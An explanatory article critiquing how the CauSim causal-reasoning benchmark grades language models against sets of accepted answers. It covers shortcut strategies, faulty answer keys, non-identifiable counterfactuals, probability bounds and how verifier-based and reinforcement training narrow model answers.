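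The last row makes the question look harder than it is, because a model can simply copy "boosted" from the question into its answer. The relevant chance level is therefore 50%. A model can beat that with a fixed answer, because "minimal exposure, normal innate immunity, mild infection" is possible for boosted, primed and naive patients alike. If it gives this answer every time and copies the vaccination status, it will pass all three intervention questions. Evaluators should calculate the score of the best fixed answer as well as that of a random guess.

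Test designers can remove the advantage of always giving the same answer by balancing the questions. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 yes/no questions about hypothetical changes, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in every category and at every level of difficulty. On four of the five question types, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question and scored exactly 50%. GPT-4o scored 52.8% overall, or 5.6% after correction for guessing. With a prompt that guided it through the causal analysis step by step, it scored 75.8%, or 51.6% after correction. Both models date from 2024.

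The formula also works for a test that mixes different kinds of questions, if the evaluator uses the average score and the average chance level. Suppose ten questions accept any of four outcomes and ten accept only one of the four. A guesser averages 62.5%, so a raw score of 80% becomes 46.7% after correction. Correcting the ten single-answer questions on their own gives the same result, because any of the four outcomes is marked correct on the other ten.

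The correction removes only blind luck. Someone who uses a shortcut that usually leads to an accepted answer will still look competent.

### Skipping abduction

The infection model is a counterexample to the claim by Astorga and colleagues that a language model can't give a valid counterfactual answer without abduction.

In the earlier example of the naive patient with community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection, "mild" is the only correct answer about a booster. Someone who ignores the recorded illness and picks a strain using the original probabilities gets an attenuated or wildtype strain 85% of the time, and then answers "mild". Someone who always assumes the most common strain, wildtype, passes every time.

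The same habit of assuming the wildtype strain would fail if the infection had been severe. Only a hypervirulent strain could have made this patient severely ill, and with that strain the infection would have been moderate after a booster, but the respondent would still answer "mild". Because 85% of naive patients with this exposure and immunity have a moderate infection, a test of randomly drawn cases would seldom expose the mistake.

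The next table covers all naive patients. Each question gives the patient's exposure, innate immunity and illness, and asks how ill the patient would have been with a different vaccination status. The percentages are pass rates under support-set grading, for cases drawn at random from the infection model.

| What the respondent does | If primed | If boosted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the wildtype strain | 100% | 83.1% |
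| Draws a strain at random and ignores the illness | 97.1% | 72.2% |
| Repeats the recorded illness | 93.1% | 3.8% |

The respondents in the first two rows skip abduction but account for what vaccination does. The respondent in the last row treats vaccination as useless and still passes 93% of the questions about primed status. In 49% of those cases, the patient's illness would really have been different.

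Exact-match scoring does not prevent these shortcuts. About 96% of the questions about boosted status have only one possible answer, and a respondent who assumes the wildtype strain gets 82% of those right.

A pair of questions that differ only in the evidence exposes the shortcut. For the patient with community exposure and normal innate immunity, the correct answer about a booster is "mild" if the recorded illness was moderate and "moderate" if it was severe. A respondent who ignores the illness and always gives the same answer can't pass both questions, and one who draws strains at random passes both only 13% of the time.

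A model can do so well by assuming the wildtype strain partly because that strain causes 65% of infections. But in the five-variable program that Astorga and colleagues use as an example of an intervention question, the values of each noise variable are equally likely, so the model has no usual value to assume.

### Copying from the question

The paper's example of a counterfactual question, about a program with a single visible variable, requires no causal reasoning. The language model only has to repeat the value "false" from the intervention. The correct answer would still be "false" if an evaluator swapped the program for a different one or deleted the evidence.

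All counterfactual and intervention questions about one-variable programs have this problem, because the intervention can only set that one variable. A tenth of the questions in the main test sets are about such programs, so copying alone can add up to ten percentage points to a model's score. That is a large share of the 14.73% that Qwen2.5-3B scored on nonsense programs before training.

However, copying doesn't explain the gains from training. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on counterfactual questions rose from 29% to 36% after training on programs GPT-5 had written. Excluding the one-variable questions, it rose from 22% to 30%, a similar gain.

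The example intervention question also has a shortcut. Four of its five visible variables affect the fifth, ZY, which is "nul" whenever any of the four has the wrong value. The intervention gives one of them, TU, the wrong value, but ZY would be "nul" anyway because another, XQ, already has the wrong value. A respondent can run the program without the intervention, overwrite TU in the result and pass without tracing the intervention's effect.

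The scripts have an optional filter that rejects interventions that don't change the answer. If the filter compares complete answers, both examples would get through, because each intervention changes the value of the variable it sets.

Copying may also explain why counterfactual questions don't look harder than intervention questions, even though they require an extra abduction step. Two small models scored slightly lower on counterfactual questions than on intervention questions before training, but higher after it.

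| Model and test set | Counterfactual, before and after training | Intervention, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, nonsense variables | 13.9% → 43.5% | 15.5% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical variables | 17.9% → 31.3% | 18.6% → 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, nonsense variables | 10.2% → 43.2% | 10.9% → 37.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical variables | 8.9% → 28.1% | 10.1% → 24.9% |

A counterfactual question can list all the visible facts of the case, and any variable that the intervention doesn't affect keeps its recorded value. Copying those values is easier than computing them from the noise, and it is sound causal reasoning if the model knows which variables stay the same. It isn't sound if the model simply copies every value except the one that the intervention sets. An evaluator could distinguish the two approaches by separately scoring the variables that the intervention can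 affect.

Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy doesn't prove a model has learned the causal mechanisms, because the model may rely on templates, patterns in the wording or other shortcuts. They suggest further tests in which the questions look the same but use kinds of equations, noise or interventions the model hasn't seen in training.

### Scores by question type

Astorga and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B on causal models based on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They used a language model to turn programs that solve these problems into causal models. Each number that a program takes as given got a noise variable whose possible values included the original number. The training used only intervention and counterfactual questions about nonsense programs.

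| Question type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Deduction | 39.3% | 44.8% |
| Counterfactual | 23.1% | 36.4% |
| Intervention | 14.1% | 15.8% |

The untrained model did best on abduction, even though this step requires running the equations backwards. This may be because abduction questions have more acceptable answers. If the chance level on the other questions were close to zero, an average chance level of 43% on abduction would lower the corrected abduction score to the level of deduction, and an average of 60% would lower it to the level of intervention.

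The abduction questions may also be easier. One of the programs subtracts the calories in breakfast, lunch and a snack from a daily allowance to find how many are left for dinner. If each of these four given numbers is simply equal to its noise value, an abduction question shows the respondent the four numbers and asks for them again, while a deduction question also requires the subtraction.

Both explanations can apply at once. In an abduction question about the infection model, a respondent can read three of the four noise values directly from the patient's vaccination status, exposure and innate immunity. If the respondent ignores the illness and always answers "wildtype" for the fourth, the strain, the complete answer passes 82.7% of the time, although only 65% of patients have that strain.

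The published scores don't include the sizes of the answer sets, so they don't show how much each explanation contributes. The scripts store every set, so the chance level would be easy to calculate.

Training also raised the counterfactual score by 13 percentage points and the intervention score by less than two. This fits the idea that the model learned to copy recorded values, but it could also have become better at abduction.

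### Valid steps from a faulty map

The closest experimental evidence comes from navigation and board games, where researchers often test a model by checking whether its next step is legal. This check works like support-set grading because any legal step passes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a simple example of the weakness of support-set scoring. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random without looking at the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

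To test real models, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. The models never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random routes.

Vafa and colleagues then used two tests that look further than the next turn. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares two different situations and checks whether the model recognises the continuations that are legal in one but not the other.

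They also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. In the table, the distinction score is the share of those distinguishing continuations that the model recognised. The last column shows results when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced.

| Routes used for training | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours |
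|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The next-turn test could not distinguish the three models, although two of them were almost useless with detours. The third handled detours much better, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others needed flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain these faults, because a map made from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one.

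The same paper found a similar problem with the board game Othello. Two models did about equally well on the legal-move test, but the one trained on championship games broke down as soon as there were detours. The one trained on synthetic games still played almost without error.

Large language models also did poorly on logic puzzles about seating three people. These puzzles resemble abduction, because each clue narrows the set of possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one arrangement, but scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction. The low compression score means that it often judged the same new clue differently after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible.

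The comparison with *CauSim* is limited because the taxi and Othello models had to infer the rules from examples, while *CauSim* includes the complete causal model in the question. The experiments show that a model can give valid answers almost all the time without a coherent picture of the domain, but not that language models rely on shortcuts when the question includes the rules.

Later work found the same gap after more training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the random taxi routes, going through the data six times instead of once. All four chose legal next turns 100% of the time, but they gave identical continuations after equivalent routes in only 32% to 71% of cases. The model that scored 71% had also learned to predict its own next internal state.

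However, a model with a lower compression score can navigate at least as well as one with a higher score. With a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, the model that scored 32% on compression completed 87% of its routes correctly, while a standard model that scored 65% completed 85%.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach by asking a model for the board position after a series of chess moves. The evaluator then compares the sequences of moves legal from the stated position with those legal from the real one. A correct position is strong evidence that the model has kept track of the game, but a wrong one is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may only have made a formatting mistake.

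In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and matched them against an opponent that made only legal moves, choosing each one to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. In ordinary tests, the models with the largest training sets had made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The opponent could still force illegal moves from all 24 models. Against models trained on ten million random games, it succeeded in at least 97% of games.

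One model that had learned from 16 million human games seemed much more reliable. When games began with moves from its training data, it made an illegal move in 11% of them against an opponent that played at random, and in just under 40% against the one that looked for weaknesses. When games began with 60 random moves instead, the rate against the opponent that looked for weaknesses rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on good games seem sound because they stay close to familiar positions. Similarly, a respondent who assumes that patients have the wildtype strain can seem sound when the patients are typical.

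## What if the set of accepted answers is wrong?

Support-set grading gives a correct response no credit if the evaluator's stored set omits it, and gives an impossible answer full credit if the set includes it. Even if the set is exactly right for the program, the program may misdescribe the system it was meant to represent.

### Rare values that sampling misses

The CauSim scripts take each noise variable's possible values from their 2,000 trial runs, not from the program's code. A value with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n runs.

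| Probability of the value | Chance of missing it in 2,000 runs | Runs needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | practically zero | 90 |
| 1% | 2 in a billion | 459 |
| 0.1% | 13.5% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 81.9% | 46,050 |

The example prompts in the paper are safe because none of their noise values has a probability below 5%. But a language model that writes causal models could easily include a rarer value. The respondent would then have an advantage over the verifier, because under the prompt's rules an unknown noise variable can take any value the code allows.

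Suppose someone adds a strain to the infection model that causes one infection in 1,000. It acts like the wildtype strain in naive and primed patients but can't infect boosted ones. Consider again the naive patient with community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection. With the original three strains, a booster could only have led to a mild infection. The new strain also fits the record, and it couldn't have infected the patient after a booster, so the correct set is now "mild" and "no infection". If none of the 2,000 runs includes the new strain, the scripts store "mild" as the only answer and label the question "deterministic". The respondent then reads in the prompt that there is a unique output, and the verifier marks "no infection" wrong.

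The missing answer does little harm to most respondents, because its probability is only about 0.1%. The error matters more when the case itself has a rare cause. The scripts draw each factual case separately, so a case can contain a value that isn't on the list. In an abduction question, the true noise value would then be missing from the accepted answers. If no listed value explained the observations, the set would be empty and the scripts would discard the question. Otherwise, the question would stay in the test with a faulty answer key.

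Sampling can also miss values when a variable has many moderately rare ones. If a noise variable had 1,000 equally likely values, 2,000 runs would miss about 135 of them on average. Going through every combination doesn't recover the missing values, because the scripts can only combine the values on their list. Reading the values from the code would be safer than sampling them.

### Questions that the limits remove

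The scripts limit the number of combinations and the size of the answer set. These limits affect which questions end up in the test, but they don't make a stored set wrong.

Suppose the limit is 10,000 combinations. The infection model never has more than 81, so the limit excludes none of its questions. In a model with five noise variables of 20 values each, a question could hide three of them (8,000 combinations) but not four (160,000). The limit would therefore rule out the standard abduction question, which hides all five. It removes the questions with the most uncertainty, and models whose noise variables have many values reach it first.

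A limit of ten answers would have a similar effect within the infection model. A question that sets a patient's vaccination status to primed and reveals only the strain has nine possible complete answers, so it would stay. Hiding the strain as well would raise the number to 18, and the question would be dropped.

The strictest limit, which Astorga and colleagues use for their main scores, keeps only questions with one answer. Suppose an evaluator picks naive patients at random, gives all the visible facts about each, and asks how ill the patient would have been with a different vaccination status. About 96% of the questions about boosted status have one answer, but only 17% of those about primed status do. If the evaluator starts with equal numbers of both, 85% of the questions kept are about boosted status.

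The remaining questions about primed status also cover an unusual group of patients, none of whom has the wildtype strain, even though it causes 65% of infections. A question about primed status has a single answer only if the record identifies the strain, and a naive patient's record never identifies the wildtype strain. Every stored answer is correct, but a score on these questions is weak evidence of how well a model would do on typical patients.

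### A program in which smoking is harmless

Errors can also arise before the scripts start, when someone turns existing knowledge into a program. Astorga and colleagues test their models on three Bayesian networks from the software package bnlearn. A Bayesian network gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. In the CANCER network, pollution and smoking affect the risk of cancer, and cancer affects the X-ray result and the risk of shortness of breath.

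An appendix gives this network as a program. Each noise variable takes one of 20 equally likely values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/19. A patient has cancer if the noise value is below the probability in the network's table.

| Patient | Cancer risk in the network | Cancer risk in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Low pollution, non-smoker | 0.1% | 5% |
| Low pollution, smoker | 3% | 5% |
| High pollution, non-smoker | 2% | 5% |
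| High pollution, smoker | 5% | 5% |

The smallest noise value above 0 is 1/19, or about 5.3%, which is higher than all four probabilities of cancer in the network, so cancer occurs only when the noise is 0, for every patient. Smoking and pollution have no effect on anything, and the overall cancer rate is 5% instead of 1.2%. The fault is confined to cancer because the other probabilities in the network are multiples of 5%, which 20 equally likely values can represent exactly.

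Would a smoker who has cancer and low exposure to pollution still have had cancer without smoking? If we use the network's probabilities and keep the same noise, the cancer implies that the noise value was below 0.03. Without smoking, only a value below 0.001 would have led to cancer, so the probability of cancer is 0.001 / 0.03, or 3.3%, and the probability of no cancer is 96.7%. In the program, however, the noise value must have been 0, which leads to cancer with or without smoking, so the support set contains only "cancer" and the answer "no cancer" gets no credit.

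The tested language model receives the program, not the original network, so this mark is fair for the question as posed. A respondent who answers "no cancer" because smoking is known to be dangerous has not followed the program. The grading matches the program but not the network it came from. After training, Qwen2.5-3B's score on this network rose from 6.5% to 11.5%. If the test used the printed program, that is evidence that the model got better at reading programs, but not that it got better at reasoning about the disease the network describes.

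The instructions for translating a network require the program to reproduce the network's probabilities, but the automatic checks compare only the variables and the arrows between them. The printed program passes such a comparison because its cancer function takes smoking as an input, even though smoking doesn't change the function's output for any noise value. The paper's success rates for translation have the same limitation, because a translation counted as successful if it passed the checks and matched the causal structure of a reference program. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B translated CANCER successfully in 74 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step and in 51 when it wrote the whole program at once. Astorga and colleagues report that they verified the reference programs by hand.

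Comparing frequencies would have exposed the fault. In 2,000 runs, the program produces about 100 cases of cancer, whereas the network implies about 23.

More noise values would make the translation accurate, but 1,000 evenly spaced ones would cause the sampling problem described above. It is better to use a few values with unequal probabilities. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994, posted online in 2013), explain that noise values can be merged if they lead to the same result in all circumstances. Five are enough for cancer:

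| Noise value | Probability | Who gets cancer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | Everyone |
| B | 1.9% | Everyone except non-smokers with low pollution |
| C | 1% | Smokers |
| D | 2% | Smokers with high pollution |
| E | 95% | Nobody |

These values reproduce all four risks. For example, a smoker with low pollution gets cancer with A, B or C, which add up to 3%. But A has a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, so the scripts would miss it 13.5% of the time. The accepted answers to the question about the smoker would then depend on the version of the program:

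| Version | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| The printed program | Cancer |
| Five noise values, all found | Cancer, no cancer |
| Five noise values, A missed | No cancer |

### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

Even a program that reproduces every probability in a network may give a counterfactual answer that the network doesn't support. As Balke and Pearl point out, several structural causal models can represent the same Bayesian network, and whoever writes the program has to choose one.

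For example, the X-ray in the CANCER network is positive for 90% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without. Suppose a patient without cancer has a positive X-ray. Would it also have been positive if the patient had had cancer? The program uses the same noise value in both cases and makes the X-ray positive if that value is below the probability. This patient's value must be below 0.2, so it is also below 0.9, and "positive" is the only possible answer.

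In another model, 10% of patients would have a positive X-ray with or without cancer, 10% only without it and 80% only with it. The rates of positive X-rays are the same as before, 90% with cancer and 20% without. But half the patients with a false positive would have had a negative X-ray if they had had cancer, so "negative" is also a possible answer.

In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) studies an even simpler pair of models, whose two support sets have nothing in common. X is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and U is a second, hidden toss. Y = U in one model and Y = X xor U in the other, where xor gives 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they match.

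| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Y after do(X = 0) | 0 or 1, 50% each | 0 or 1, 50% each |
| Y after do(X = 1) | 0 or 1, 50% each | 0 or 1, 50% each |
| U, if we observe X = 0 and Y = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y in that case, had X been 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting Y instead of X doesn't help, because X stays a fair coin toss in both models. Emadi proves that no number of experiments of this kind can distinguish them. The counterfactual question has a single answer under each model, so it would qualify for a test of single-answer questions, but the two answer keys contradict each other.

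*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the same problem with a bet on a coin toss, an example it credits to Judea Pearl. In one game, a player wins by guessing the toss correctly. In the other, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of the guess. A spectator who can't see the coin can't tell which game is being played, because half of all guesses win in both. But if a winner had guessed differently, they would have lost the first game and still won the second.

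Each independent pair of X and Y doubles the number of rival models, because either of the two equations can be chosen for it. Ten pairs therefore allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, all of which give the same results in every experiment. Suppose a question gives all 20 values and asks what the ten Y values would have been if every X had been the opposite. Each of the 1,024 possible lists of Y values is then the only correct answer under exactly one of the models.

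The sets of accepted answers can also differ in size. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) compares a model whose output ignores the input with one that assigns a different output to every input. Both make each output equally likely for any input. If there are six inputs and six outputs and we observe one output, a different input would have given the same output under the first model and one of the other five under the second, so the first set contains one answer and the second contains five.

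This problem affects intervention questions less. Emadi shows that observations determine the result of every intervention if the causal graph is known, the noise variables are independent and every combination of values can occur. An evaluator can then check the set of possible outcomes against data, and can often run an experiment if the conditions don't hold. Even perfect data may not determine the set for a counterfactual question.

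Including the program in the question determines the answer, but for a network such as CANCER, part of that answer comes from the translation rule. An evaluator who asks about real patients without providing the causal model would be grading respondents on whether they guessed the evaluator's assumptions.

### Bounds over all compatible models

Balke and Pearl consider every model that fits the data and calculate the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to an outcome. In their example, Bob goes to 90% of the parties his friend Ann goes to and misses 90% of the ones she misses. Both are absent from tonight's party, and the question is whether Bob would have gone if Ann had.

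Whatever the reasons for Bob's behaviour, they can have only four effects on his attendance. The two percentages determine how common each one is, except for one unknown number, x:

| Effect on Bob | Probability |
|---|---|
| He comes whether or not Ann does | x |
| He comes only if Ann comes | 90% − x |
| He comes only if Ann stays away | 10% − x |
| He never comes | x |

Since probabilities can't be negative, x lies between 0% and 10%. Both friends are absent, so only the second and fourth rows remain, with a total probability of 90%. The probability that Bob would have come is therefore (90% − x) / 90%, which lies between 88.9% and 100%.

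Balke and Pearl give two stories that fit the data. If illness or work sometimes keeps Bob at home regardless of Ann, the answer is 90%. If the exceptions happen only because Bob is sometimes angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry. So "Bob would have stayed away" is unlikely in the first story and impossible in the second. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the same kind of family of models for yes/no variables, in which one free number changes the counterfactuals but not the results of any observation or experiment.

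The method also helps with the two infection models described earlier that no trial comparing naive with primed patients can distinguish. The table shows the probability that a naive patient with community exposure and normal innate immunity would have had a mild infection if primed.

| Recorded illness | Printed model | Rival model | All compatible models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 23.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% to 23.5% |
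| Severe | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |

For a moderately ill patient, "mild" and "moderate" are both possible under every model compatible with the data, and "moderate" is always more likely. For a severely ill patient, the data don't restrict the probability at all.

Bounds can be narrow even without strong assumptions. Balke and Pearl imagine a lawsuit against a company that mailed samples of an antacid called PeptAid to a random 10% of households. The plaintiff, Mr Smith, received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. In the invented data, PeptAid lowers the risk of an ulcer by 15 to 23 percentage points on average. But among people who, like Mr Smith, received the sample, took it and developed an ulcer, at most 7% would have developed one without taking it, so PeptAid almost certainly harmed him.

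A support set contains the outcomes that one model allows, while bounds contain the probabilities that a whole family of models allows. Under some models in the family, Mr Smith's support set would include both "ulcer" and "no ulcer", but it would not show that "no ulcer" has a probability of at least 93% under every model in the family.

An examiner who has data but no agreed model could use bounds on an outcome's probability to decide whether to accept it as an answer. Every compatible model allows the outcome if the lower bound is above zero, and none does if the upper bound is zero. If the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is above zero, the mark depends on an assumption the examiner can't test with data. For the smoker with cancer, the probability of "no cancer" is between 96.7% and 100%. The printed program accepts only "cancer", so its answer set is wrong under every model that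 fits the network.

Bounds can be wrong too, because they rely on the causal graph. Hidden common causes usually make them wider. Balke and Pearl can find exact bounds by linear programming if the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. Otherwise, they warn, the search may stop at a local optimum and give a range that is too narrow. Later work on computing bounds includes *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023), which has an application to palliative care.

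### Sets that exclude nothing

A set can also be complete and exact but still useless. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes an imaginary trial of a medicine at doses from 0 to 10. At each dose, patients' health scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. What would she have scored at dose 6?

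De Lara sets out three models that agree with the trial at every dose:

| Assumption | Alice's score at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 6.9 |
| The ranking is reversed | 12.6 |
| Scores at the two doses are correlated (0.61) | Any number, most likely between 6.5 and 9.6 |

The first two models each accept only one answer, and those answers differ, while the third accepts every answer. De Lara argues that choosing among such models requires an assumption rather than an estimate, and proposes a way to state the choice separately from the parts of the model that a trial can test. Some common models make this choice implicitly. For example, an equation that only adds noise to an average, as in the first model, implies that patients keep their rank.

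Support-set grading does not work under the third model, which uses a continuous scale. Every exact score on that scale has a probability of zero, so a rule that accepts only answers with nonzero probability would accept none. The usual mathematical definition avoids this by including a number in the support if every interval around it has a positive probability. A bell curve never reaches zero, so this definition includes every number, and a health score of minus one million would earn full marks.

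A similar problem can occur with a short list of outcomes. In the infection model, a naive patient can't escape infection. Suppose that in one case in a million, a clerk enters one of the four outcomes at random, and the question asks what the record will show. "No infection" now has a probability of 1 in 4 million, so the support contains all four outcomes. This tiny change to the model makes the only wrong answer correct, unless the evaluator sets a threshold above zero. The expected Brier loss of any forecast would hardly change.

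Realistic models tend to contain many small chances of this kind, such as measurement errors, unusual patients and mixed-up samples. The more of them a modeller includes, the fewer answers the support excludes. Leaving them out makes the support more selective, but it may then exclude outcomes that do happen. The coarse noise in the CANCER program excluded an outcome with a probability of 97%.

Data alone can't settle which outcomes belong in the set. If an outcome never appears in 2,000 patients, its true probability could still be 0.15%, since an outcome that rare has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample that size. An evaluator who calls it impossible needs a rule that forbids it, such as the infection model's rule that every naive patient gets two extra risk points.

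## What does a model learn when every possible answer earns the same reward?

Astorga and colleagues use their verifier both to grade tests and to choose training examples. If several answers to a question pass, this selection teaches a model to avoid impossible answers but does not favor likely answers over unlikely ones.

### How CauSim picks its training examples

The training procedure has four steps:

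1. The model answers each training question several times, writing out its reasoning.
2. The verifier compares each answer with the stored set.
3. The scripts keep one solution that passes, by default the first correct one. A question with no correct solution drops out.
4. The model trains to reproduce the kept solutions, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The cycle then repeats with larger programs. The main model trained on blocks of programs with two, four, six and eight visible variables, totaling 64,800 questions, and each block started with the model produced by the previous one. This worked better than having the original model write all the solutions at the start, and better than training only on the smallest or only on the largest programs.

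The main experiments focus on single-answer questions, where every kept answer is the same. The effects described below would appear if someone trained a model on questions with several answers, which Astorga and colleagues leave to future work.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so the solutions kept for training can include faulty reasoning. For example, if a model passes by always assuming the wildtype strain, training on its solutions would reinforce that assumption.

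### Which answer gets reinforced

Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives the answer a, and let s be the total probability it puts on possible answers. For a possible answer a to be the first correct one, every earlier sample must be wrong. With n samples, the chance of this is

q(a) × [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹] = q(a) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] / s

The chance that at least one sample is correct is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Dividing by it gives the distribution of the kept answers:

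q(a) / s

The impossible answers are gone, and the possible ones keep the same proportions relative to each other. The formula doesn't include the true probability p(a). Taking more samples makes a question more likely to contribute an example, but doesn't change which answer that example is likely to contain.

If the naive patient with community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection had been primed, the infection would have been mild with probability 23.5% and moderate with probability 76.5%. Suppose an untrained model answers "mild" 60% of the time, "moderate" 30% and "severe", which is impossible, 10%. Among the kept answers, which exclude "severe", the expected share of "mild" is 60 / 90, or 66.7%. Training removes the impossible answer but leaves the model's preference for the less likely outcome intact.

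### Random drift over several rounds

The expected share stays at 66.7% in every later round, but the actual share drifts randomly. Suppose each round contains ten questions of this kind, and the model then gives each answer in the same proportion as in the ten kept solutions. The first round might keep seven "mild" and three "moderate" answers. The next round then starts from 70% and might keep five of each. If all ten kept answers in a round are the same, the model never gives the other answer again.

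After t rounds with N kept answers each, the variance of the share is x(1 − x)[1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ], where x is the starting share of two thirds. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Rounds | Expected share of "mild" | Standard deviation, 10 answers per round | Standard deviation, 100 answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 66.7% | 27.6 | 9.4 |
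| 10 | 66.7% | 38.0 | 14.6 |

If the rounds continued indefinitely, the model would end up always answering "mild" in two thirds of runs and always answering "moderate" in the rest. With only four blocks and thousands of questions, drift would probably be small for common types of question, but it could be large for a type that occurs only a few times.

### A push towards the favorite

Many other developers train with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that score above the model's average and lowers the probability of the rest. With this method, the expected change in the relative probability of two answers is not zero, even when they earn the same reward.

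Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the change for an idealised learner that follows the average update exactly. The push on an answer equals its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With a reward of 1 for possible answers and 0 for impossible ones, the average reward is s, so "mild" and "moderate" both exceed it by 1 − s. But the model gives "mild" twice as often, so "mild" gets twice the push:

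rate of change of ln(q(mild) / q(moderate)) = (q(mild) − q(moderate)) × (1 − s)

The model's favorite therefore gains on the other answer for as long as the model still makes mistakes. Following the equations from the same starting point gives these figures:

| Impossible answers remaining | Share of "mild" among possible answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

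The true share is 23.5%, so the model moves steadily away from it. A model that initially favored "moderate" would first move toward the true share and then overshoot it.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one answer is inevitable. In this example, collapse is inevitable only in the long run, because the push toward one answer weakens as the errors disappear. Each row of the table takes roughly ten times as long to reach as the one before. If a model never gave an impossible answer, there would be no push at all.

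### What a penalty for change can do

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a strength β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the distribution that such training aims for. If q₀ is the starting distribution and r the reward, the best achievable distribution is proportional to

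q₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays where it started. In the example, the target is 66.7% "mild" and 33.3% "moderate", as with CauSim's selection. β affects only how much probability is left on "severe", which is about 0.0005% at β = 0.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the same formula more favorably. It proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability, and calls this avoiding mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues agree on the mathematics but apply a stricter standard. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million stays near that probability, so it will almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

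A different reward can move the model to the true probabilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is positive for outputs that the starting model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. If the reward for each answer is β × ln(p(a) / q₀(a)), the formula above reduces to p(a). With β = 1, "moderate" would earn about +0.94 and "mild" about −0.94, although both are possible. Setting these rewards requires the true probabilities, which the CauSim verifier has the information to calculate.

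### Narrowing in experiments

The clearest experimental evidence comes from questions with one correct answer. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with correct-or-incorrect rewards. They sampled many responses to each question, often thousands, and counted the question as solved if at least one response was correct.

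One small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. Overall, all eight trained models lost more questions than they gained, though some by only a few.

An evaluator who looks at one answer per question can miss the losses. The table shows two tasks on which Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL model.

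| Task | Attempts per question | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph coloring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The answers also became more alike. Over 32 responses per question, ProRL's accuracy on maths rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its final answers, which measures how spread out they are, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. That is equivalent to going from an even split among about 3.7 answers to an even split among about 1.9. Most of this narrowing is welcome when a question has one correct answer, but the same tendency would remove correct answers when a question has several.

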